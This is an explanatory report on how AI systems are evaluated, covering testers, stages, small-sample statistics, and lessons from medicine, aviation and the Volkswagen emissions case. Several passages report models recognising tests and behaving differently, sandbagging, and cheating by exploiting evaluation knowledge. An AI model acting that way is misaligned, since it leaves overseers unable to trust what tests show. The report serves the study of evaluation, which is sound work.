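# Who tests AI systems, when, and for what purpose

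## What is tested, by whom, and at which stage

An AI test, or evaluation, is a planned procedure for gathering evidence about what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what happens when people use it. Tests range from exam questions that a computer marks in minutes to months of reading real conversations. The company that trains an AI model usually tests it first and most. Later tests come from independent research groups, state institutes, hospitals or banks that want to use the model, and authorities that enforce the law, all of which have their own reasons for testing.

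Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* acknowledges that the field has no single agreed way to categorise these tests. Developers and researchers mostly use "test" and "evaluation" interchangeably, while NIST, the US standards agency, treats testing as one of several methods of evaluation in its *Outline* (2025) for a future standard. This disagreement over terms does little harm, but being unclear about what somebody tested does more.

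### Model, system and use

jAImes is a free public chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease for patients and their families in Germany. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, describe how it works. A patient types a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from the US company Anthropic, receives it and queries a library of 221 curated documents. A smaller model from the French company Mistral drafts an answer from whatever the search retrieves, and Claude then puts the draft into plain language and adds standard safety messages. Written instructions forbid diagnosis and advice on doses, and they prescribe an emergency response if a user mentions suicide.

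A tester could examine three things in this arrangement. The first is the model, which is the trained network before anyone adds tools, instructions or safeguards. The second is the system, which is the model together with those additions and a user interface; jAImes is a system with two models inside it. The third is the system in use by particular people, including what they type, what they leave out and what they do with the answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting tests, makes much the same distinction, with separate labels for the model, the system and the environment of users and institutions around it.

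Results for the three can differ widely. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios directly to three models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked on the same scenarios. Participants who could consult one of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group that mostly used internet search or its own knowledge did better. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms, and users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

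The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are several generations old, so the size of the gap may well have changed. But both losses arise in the conversation, so an exam that the model takes alone cannot measure either. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the problem starts even earlier, because a benchmark supplies a case already described in clinical terms, while a patient has a complaint and doesn't know which details matter.

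A small NIST pilot suggests that an application can do better in real use than the model's score indicates, as well as worse. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes how five organisations submitted seven applications for testing with scripted prompts, with deliberate attacks and with people doing everyday tasks. NIST (2025) scored the risk out of ten, higher being worse. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the scripted prompts and 2.80 with people, while a chatbot for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 and 4.29. The meal planner faced only eight scripted prompts, so the decimals mean little, but the opposite shifts suggest that results from one kind of test may not predict results from another.

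### Kinds of test

Capability tests measure the most a model or system can do, for example in answering medical licensing questions or finding software flaws. Developers also use them before release to look for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes such tests for areas where a model could pose catastrophic risks.

Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when it could do otherwise. For example, Anthropic measures how often its models mention hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time.

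In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, or account checks.

In user studies, researchers give people a task and an AI system to do it with, as Bean and colleagues did. NIST calls its own version "field testing", although its testers follow set tasks.

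Field monitoring examines what real users do with a system after release. For jAImes, a separate AI model assessed all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days and rated 88.6% of them good. Neurologists then reviewed the most worrying flagged conversations and confirmed five critical events. In one, a user expressed suicidal thoughts shortly after a diagnosis and received no crisis contacts. The neurologists also read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the model had rated good and found clinically critical errors in four, including an unsuitable drug recommendation for Parkinson's dementia.

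### Who tests

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. For jAImes, the developers are Anthropic and Mistral. A developer has the weights, the training records and every unreleased version, and normally understands them best technically. It also has the most to gain from a good result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns.

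The deployer puts a system to use for a particular purpose. For example, Parkinson Stiftung, a German foundation, operates the chatbot jAImes and paid a small firm, smardis.tech, to build it. Deployers know their users and can decline a product, but they rarely see inside the model. According to NIST, a model's developer seldom learns how resellers and end users will apply it, while end users know the setting but lack the developer's technical insight. A deployer's interest in the test result is mixed, because it bears the consequences of a bad product but may already have paid for it.

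An outside evaluator is a non-government body, separate from the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses the common terms "first-party evaluation" for the developer's tests and "third-party evaluation" for everyone else's. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, an outside evaluator, among the organisations that have tested its models. Outside evaluators may have deep expertise, but they have no legal power, and what they can find depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make this dependence explicit. At the lowest level, auditors get a few weeks, access to several versions of the system through a programming interface, and a little internal information. The next level takes months and includes internal documents, staff interviews,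 and the ability to remove safeguards and examine them.

Some outside researchers test AI products without the developer's invitation. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases after its launch in January 2026. Such researchers have no obligations to the developer, but they can start only once the public is already exposed to the product.

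Government institutes test AI models but usually cannot forbid their release. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in October 2026). Developers give them access voluntarily, and that access can be extensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes received several early versions of its safeguards to attack. But in September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the UK institute had not received the Mythos 5.1 model before its release.

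A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand evidence, impose penalties or restrict a product. It is concerned with compliance and often depends on evidence that companies produce. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that EU law and US guidance both treat evaluation as indispensable but leave the benchmarks and methods largely to industry. How a deployer describes its product can determine whether a regulator has authority over it. For example, an external legal assessment placed jAImes outside the EU's medical device rules because its stated purpose is general information.

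### Testing to learn, to decide and to assure

Two testers with the same access and the same questions may still have different purposes. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluations for development, for choosing between models, for deployment and for research, and note that their design priorities often conflict. For judging a testing programme, it is enough to distinguish between testing to learn and repair, testing to decide, and testing to assure others.

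People who test a system to learn about it want to find failures quickly and in detail, then change the system in response. The score itself hardly matters to them. In an example from El Filali and Bedar, the useful signal is a model's 20-point drop on a standard benchmark after its makers refresh the training data.

A test meant to inform a decision needs a fixed version of the system, tasks that resemble the intended use, a standard of adequacy set beforehand, and someone who will act on the result. Assurance must also convince people who were not there, so it needs a tester they have reason to trust and a record they can check. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that the reviewer should examine how people built the system as well as its results. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the recorded version, purpose, users and conditions, so that it does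 not automatically apply to another hospital or group of patients.

jAImes shows what happens when repair work has to support a decision. Before launch, clinicians and an internal user group tried the chatbot for about six months, sometimes with deliberate attacks, and the builder used their comments to write its instructions. That was probably worth doing. But Lange and colleagues call the phase formative: nobody documented it as a validation study, and it caught none of the failures that monitoring later found. They think that a more systematic study might have caught some. Testers who fix each fault as they find it finish with a list of solved problems, and the list gives no estimate of how many unsolved ones remain. (Even a well-designed test has statistical limits on this point.)

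Tests that restrict a model's answers are easier to score, but the restriction can distort the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, each standing for a level of urgency from staying at home to going to the emergency department, and graded 960 responses against doctors' judgements. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the advice was not urgent enough, although those 64 came from only two clinical situations, an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis. The letter format may account for some of the errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared formats on five general-purpose models, none of them ChatGPT Health, and found 63.6% of responses correct under the constrained format and 70.1% when the questions read more like a patient's own. A committee that must choose between products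 may accept this distortion to make results comparable, but the format is a poor fit for an engineer who wants to know what patients will actually read.

Results produced for internal comparison also provide poor assurance. Anthropic scores its models on eight misleading behaviours, even in sessions where those behaviours are unlikely to come up, and advises that the scores are most useful for comparing models. A customer would be wrong to read such a score as the rate at which the model misleads people. NIST took care to avoid a similar misreading of its pilot. The pilot's plan emphasises that the programme does not certify anything, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues more broadly that current evaluations help people optimise and compare models but offer limited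 insight to an organisation deciding whether to use one.

### The stages

According to Kalkar and colleagues, independent testers can check a model before release, a product built on it, a deployment in a specific setting, and the system once it is in use. A model is released when people outside the developer and its testers can first use it, whether access is limited or general. Checks at two earlier stages fall mainly to the developer: during training, and at the start of internal use, when the developer's own staff and AI agents begin using a new model, often well before the public can.

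| Stage | Usual tester | Object tested | Main purpose | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Developer | Unfinished versions of the model | Learn and repair | Continue, change or stop the training |
| Before internal use | Developer | Model, with the tools that staff and agents will have | Decide | Allow internal use, and under what restrictions |
| Before release | Developer; outside evaluators and government institutes by invitation | Model, and system with its safeguards | Decide; assure others | Release, limit access, strengthen safeguards or delay |
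| Before use in a particular setting | Deployer, sometimes with an outside evaluator | System, ideally with its intended users | Decide | Adopt, adapt, restrict or reject |
| After release | Deployer and developer; researchers, government institutes and regulators | System in use | Learn and repair; assure others | Leave alone, repair, restrict or withdraw |

The fourth row calls for what NIST terms validation, which means checking that a product meets the needs of a specific use. Verification, by contrast, checks the product against a written specification. Only someone who knows the use can validate a product for it, so NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, 2026) offers organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment from their own objectives rather than a ready-made exam.

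Real cases fit the table only loosely. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT Health, so the third and fourth rows combine, and no separate organisation with its own patients stands between the model and the public. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, notes that a deployer may also act as a developer by fine-tuning a model (training it further). Fine-tuning can remove dangers or make them worse, and the original developer's test results no longer describe the model the deployer runs. The builders of jAImes used their models as released. Who has a legal duty to test in such cases is a separate question.

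Testing returns to an earlier stage with every new version of a model or change of instructions. The builder of jAImes revised its instructions after launch day, kept the configuration fixed for the 129 days of the study and changed it again afterwards, so the published figures are for a configuration no longer in use. An organisation can also do almost no testing at a given stage. jAImes went from informal trials to public use with no structured validation in between, and the failure of its emergency response was discovered only in a review of the logs after the study ended. The conversations were anonymous, so nobody could follow up with the user.

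## Why one test is rarely enough

If the builder of jAImes had run a structured test before launch and every answer had passed, that would have been useful evidence. But it would not have shown how often the chatbot would fail with many more users, whether next month's version would behave the same way, how far patients' questions differ from the tester's, what a more skilled tester could have got the models to do, or whether the models recognised the test. A larger version of the same test would help with only some of these problems.

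### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%, since a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley.

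A system that passes 10,000 trials without a failure may still fail 0.03% of the time. At that rate, 10 million uses a day would produce about 3,000 failures.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | About 11 a year |

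The bound is the highest rate the test did not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using the bound as a cautious estimate can lead to errors in later calculations. For example, a hospital that compares two products by their bounds may only be comparing the sizes of the two tests.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the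 difference if it exists, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, objects that this calculation considers only a car's mileage. Nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it beforehand, so the writer and colleagues ask how much a record of driving without incident adds to that confidence. They still find strong safety claims hard to prove, because the final level of confidence depends heavily on the initial level.

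Engineers had met the problem earlier in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. Repairing faults during testing doesn't make the method practical, because the remaining faults are the ones that appear least often. For one experimental program, they estimated that it would take about 340,000 years to find the last fault that needed fixing.

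According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. By the same formula, 10,000 trials without a failure give about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the next 10 million uses all go well.

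Language models are much quicker to test than aircraft, and a tester with enough computing power can run a million prompts. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that when cheap computing makes very long tests feasible, it matters more whether the test equipment works and whether each answer is judged correctly. For AI systems, the judge is often another model, and the one that assessed jAImes's conversations missed some critical errors. If an assessor catches only half of all failures, 10,000 trials without a flagged failure put an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate, instead of 0.03%. If it never flags a certain kind of failure, running more trials won't help testers estimate how often that kind occurs.

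Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a small sample. A prompt that a model refuses once may still get a harmful answer in one attempt out of a thousand. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general statistical conditions, the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

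One study tested risk forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time, which is more worrying than being too high.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, that the sample is large enough to show how the extremes behave, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. In the example above, going from 10,000 trials to a single day's 10 million uses is already an increase of that size.

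Repeating the same test helps with this problem, but slowly. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold, a tester needs ten times as many trials without a failure, and must mark them accurately enough for the result to be reliable.

### Changes after the test

A test result describes the version the tester had. After the test, a deployer may connect the model to a new tool, fine-tune it or rewrite its instructions, and the developer may update the model or loosen a filter. Even a change of instructions can matter. Telling a model to act as a health assistant, for example, might make it more likely to choose options that increase its own power, so Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 different sets of instructions for sales, medical and other assistants.

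Repairing a system also changes it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how serious the new one may be. They see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, so part of the earlier evidence has to be gathered again.

A good record with earlier versions gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good updates, the next would still have a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

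After a system changes, repeating the same test on the new version helps, but running more trials on the old version doesn't. Repeating an automated test may cost little, but the test may not cover what has changed. For example, a set of medical questions can't show what a chatbot does once it can send email, so that requires a new test. If people are likely to remove a safeguard, testers can measure the model without it in advance.

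### Differences between test and use

A program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, which fail much more often at some sites than at others. They knew of no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

A system can pass a test without a failure and still fail more often in real use than the result suggests, because the test prompts may differ from what users ask. For example, a chatbot might handle everything well except questions about combining two drugs, where it fails 1% of the time. If such questions make up 0.1% of the test and 10% of real use, a test of 10,000 prompts contains ten of them, and the chatbot has about a 90% chance of passing without a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the mix of prompts in the test,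 but in real use the chatbot fails 0.1% of the time, which means 10,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses.

Attackers make the mismatch worse by searching for questions that a system handles badly. Ordinary users can also make it worse unintentionally, like the participants in Bean and colleagues' study who left out symptoms.

Self-driving cars provide a lot of real data on this problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with passengers and no human driver. The analysis compares crashes with the distance driven, which makes it stronger evidence than a count of crashes alone, but its conclusions apply only to the places, roads and conditions in which those cars operated. Lin and colleagues contrast this analysis with California's reports of how often test drivers took over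 from the software. Each company chose its own routes and testing strategy, so a low number of takeovers might be due to a good car or to easy roads. They argue that more data improve an evaluation only when they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

Adding more prompts from the same unrepresentative source would make the result more precise but would not correct its bias. Correcting it takes a different sample, which usually means a different tester or a later stage of testing. The new sample could come from attackers who adapt to the system, a healthcare deployer that knows its patients, or monitoring of real conversations.

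### Capability tests give a lower bound

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves a task in a fair test can solve that task, but a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with those prompts, those tools and that number of attempts. The score may rise with better elicitation, which is the tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do.

Extra attempts alone can make a large difference. A model that succeeds on 1% of tries will probably fail a test that allows one try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern when they sampled repeatedly with harmful requests. Prompts that were usually refused sometimes produced useful instructions.

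The wording of the question can matter even more. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether transcripts of AI conversations came from tests or from real use. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when given one question about the user's motivation, but more than 89% of the time when given one about where the transcript came from. A tester who asked only about motivation would have concluded that the model lacked an ability it had. Li and colleagues also found that questions selected to suit one model could work poorly on others, so giving every model identical prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

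A test score is usually a lower bound on a model's ability, but Li and colleagues note that models sometimes cheat by exploiting the knowledge that a task is an evaluation, and the score can then overstate their ability. They also note that a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and its true ability may then be far above its score.

More attempts at the same tasks raise the lower bound somewhat. Raising it further requires better prompts, better tools, fine-tuning or more computing time, and a second tester with different skills may find what the first one missed. However, Jones and colleagues warn that testers who optimise a prompt to produce a behaviour can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice, so such a result is poor evidence of how often ordinary users will meet the behaviour.

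### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that somebody is testing it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, the test doesn't measure how it behaves in ordinary use. It might behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* measures how well AI models recognise tests. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They selected up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20 and asked it those questions about each transcript. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76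 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family. Newer models have since replaced these, and if the trend continued, they recognise tests more reliably still.

An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), on which *EvalDetectBench* builds, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in *EvalDetectBench*, because the transcripts and questions differ. Li and colleagues also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model had written them. Every model they compared rated text by one Claude model as the most natural. They developed a partial correction for this effect.

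These studies ask the model directly. Li and colleagues treat the answer as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. That is reasonable if the model answers honestly and the questions suit it. But asking is itself a capability test, so poorly chosen questions would make the limit too low.

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six models whose weights are public. They compared each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and derived a pattern that distinguishes the two. At the best layer of each model, this pattern separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. But an AI judge that read 3,000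 answers from each model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

A tester who searches a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will therefore probably miss cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found such remarks extremely rarely and considers it likely that models are sometimes aware of being tested without revealing it. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because the studies count remarks differently. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", while Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt.

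The evidence on whether models behave differently when they detect a test is much less settled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a study in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may help explain the conflict. In the open models it studied, detecting a test and behaving differently were only weakly linked, although it examined the change in behaviour in depth for just one model.

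Many models can recognise many tests, and some behave differently in some circumstances when they do. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much their behaviour changes, so a tester can't simply adjust a score to allow for it. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

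Repeating the same test doesn't help, because every repetition contains the same clues that it is a test. A more realistic test may help. Li and colleagues describe a method in which the tester takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own, but this requires access to real conversations. Testers with access to the model's internals can also try adjusting its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used such adjustments to make it behave during the test as it did with real users. It is less certain how well this would work on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

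### When one test is enough

One test can settle a question if the margin is wide. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a small model could break into a company's network unaided, and the model can't complete the first of ten steps, even with hints, good tools and many attempts. Better elicitation might get it through a step or two, but is very unlikely to get it through all ten, and a model that weak is unlikely to be hiding its ability. The tester can reasonably stop there. The conclusion holds for that model with those tools, but is weaker if somebody fine-tunes the model or gives it much better tools.

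A single confirmed failure can also be enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. If one attacker gets past a safeguard, that shows the safeguard can be broken.

A small test can be enough to support a modest claim. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that a fleet's crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers, and their hundred cars would cover that distance in about a month. For a tool that drafts meeting notes, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, which may be all its users need to know if they check the notes anyway.

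## How medicines, aircraft and cars divide their testing

Regulators would not approve a new heart drug or an airliner after just 300 trials without a failure. Those who oversee medicines, aircraft and cars have spent decades deciding how much testing is needed before sale, who should do it and how much can wait until afterwards. They reached different answers, and each system has at times failed to prevent serious harm.

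### Medicines

In the United States, the company that develops a drug tests it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results justify selling it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, told Microsoft that the biggest myth about clinical trials is that the FDA performs them. The agency's influence comes from its power to keep a drug off the market. Carpenter thinks that without this power, companies would run fewer randomised trials and the evidence would probably be less rigorous.

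Drug testing begins in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving the drug to people, a company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing information and study plans. The agency then has 30 days to object. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose participants to unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. According to FDA's *Step 3*, holds are rare, and companies have wide latitude in designing trials. The agency describes the human stages roughly as follows.

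| Stage | People | Length | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects? |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit these patients, and does it have less common or delayed side effects? |
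| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients | Varies | What else emerges once the drug is on sale? |

Trials enroll more people as researchers learn more about a drug, so only a few people take it while its effects are least certain. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 33% from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 25% to 30% beyond Phase 3. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 6% or 7% of drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

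The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, at a particular dose and by a particular route, such as injection. Much of the trial work goes into establishing these details, without which approval would be of little use to a doctor.

Some harms still appear only after approval, many because they are too rare for trials to detect reliably. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it during the trials, there is a 74% chance that none of them suffers liver failure (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74). If a million people then take it, about 100 will suffer liver failure. Trials also last only a few years, and researchers decide who qualifies, so the participants may be healthier than later patients or take fewer other medicines. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial found extra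 heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for more than 18 months.

Companies therefore run Phase 4 studies, and the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. This later work matters more when the agency approves a drug on indirect evidence. For a cancer drug, the FDA may accept evidence that tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Carpenter is open to such shortcuts but says they create a need for follow-up.

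### Aircraft

Aviation authorities also require approval before use, but they examine the design and then each aircraft built to it. Alp describes four purposes of testing in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Manufacturers test to develop a design, to verify that it works and is robust, to show an authority that it complies with regulations, and to confirm that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate.

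A manufacturer can also show compliance through analysis, inspection, earlier findings or a system's architecture. These other kinds of evidence are nearly essential in aviation because testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that flight software needs.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of every design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make many of the checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and can start work early, but the company whose design they are checking pays their salaries.

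The best-known test of this arrangement was the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified and airlines began flying in 2017. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). In both, faulty readings from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In their final report, the committee's majority staff blamed wrong technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

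One of those assumptions, found in federal guidelines, was that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten. Boeing had no duty to share this result with the FAA or its customers and kept it to itself. Business Jet Traveler reported that the committee called this "inconceivable and inexcusable". The committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside the company but didn't take them to the FAA, and Boeing never adequately changed the design in response.

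Other investigators reached different conclusions about whether delegation itself was at fault. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved with MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was effective. These findings are compatible, because delegation can work well for routine checks and still fail when the person who finds a problem has to choose between an employer and a regulator. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf inside a company.

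### Cars

Under the United States' system of self-certification, a car manufacturer declares that its cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The national road safety agency later buys and tests some of them and can order a recall. In the European Union, an authority in one member state must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, and the approval is valid across the EU. The American system gets new models to buyers sooner, but a defect may be found only when the cars are on the road. The European system catches more defects before sale if its tests are good, but offers little protection against problems that those tests can't detect.

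For exhaust emissions, unlike crash safety, American law requires a manufacturer to get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car. To get one, the manufacturer submits its own results from a published test and describes the car's emission controls, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice. Volkswagen's diesel cars therefore went through prior approval in both the United States and Europe.

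### The Volkswagen diesel case

The official American test measured a car's exhaust pollutants on a dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver followed a set speed profile that imitated a city trip with frequent stops, covering 11 miles in about 31 minutes. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that a standard, public procedure lets an independent laboratory test every car fairly. With such a procedure, a manufacturer also knows exactly when its cars need to be clean.

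The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, exposed the problem with a team it hired at West Virginia University. The ICCT expected diesel cars sold in the United States to have low emissions of nitrogen oxides, and it wanted to show European legislators that this was feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The team tested three cars in the spring of 2013. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387.

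*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions from three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven on five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

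The two worst cars had passed the official test in a California state laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. Obvious explanations for their higher emissions on the road didn't fit. The researchers checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which usually makes a car cleaner than the cold start included in the laboratory test.

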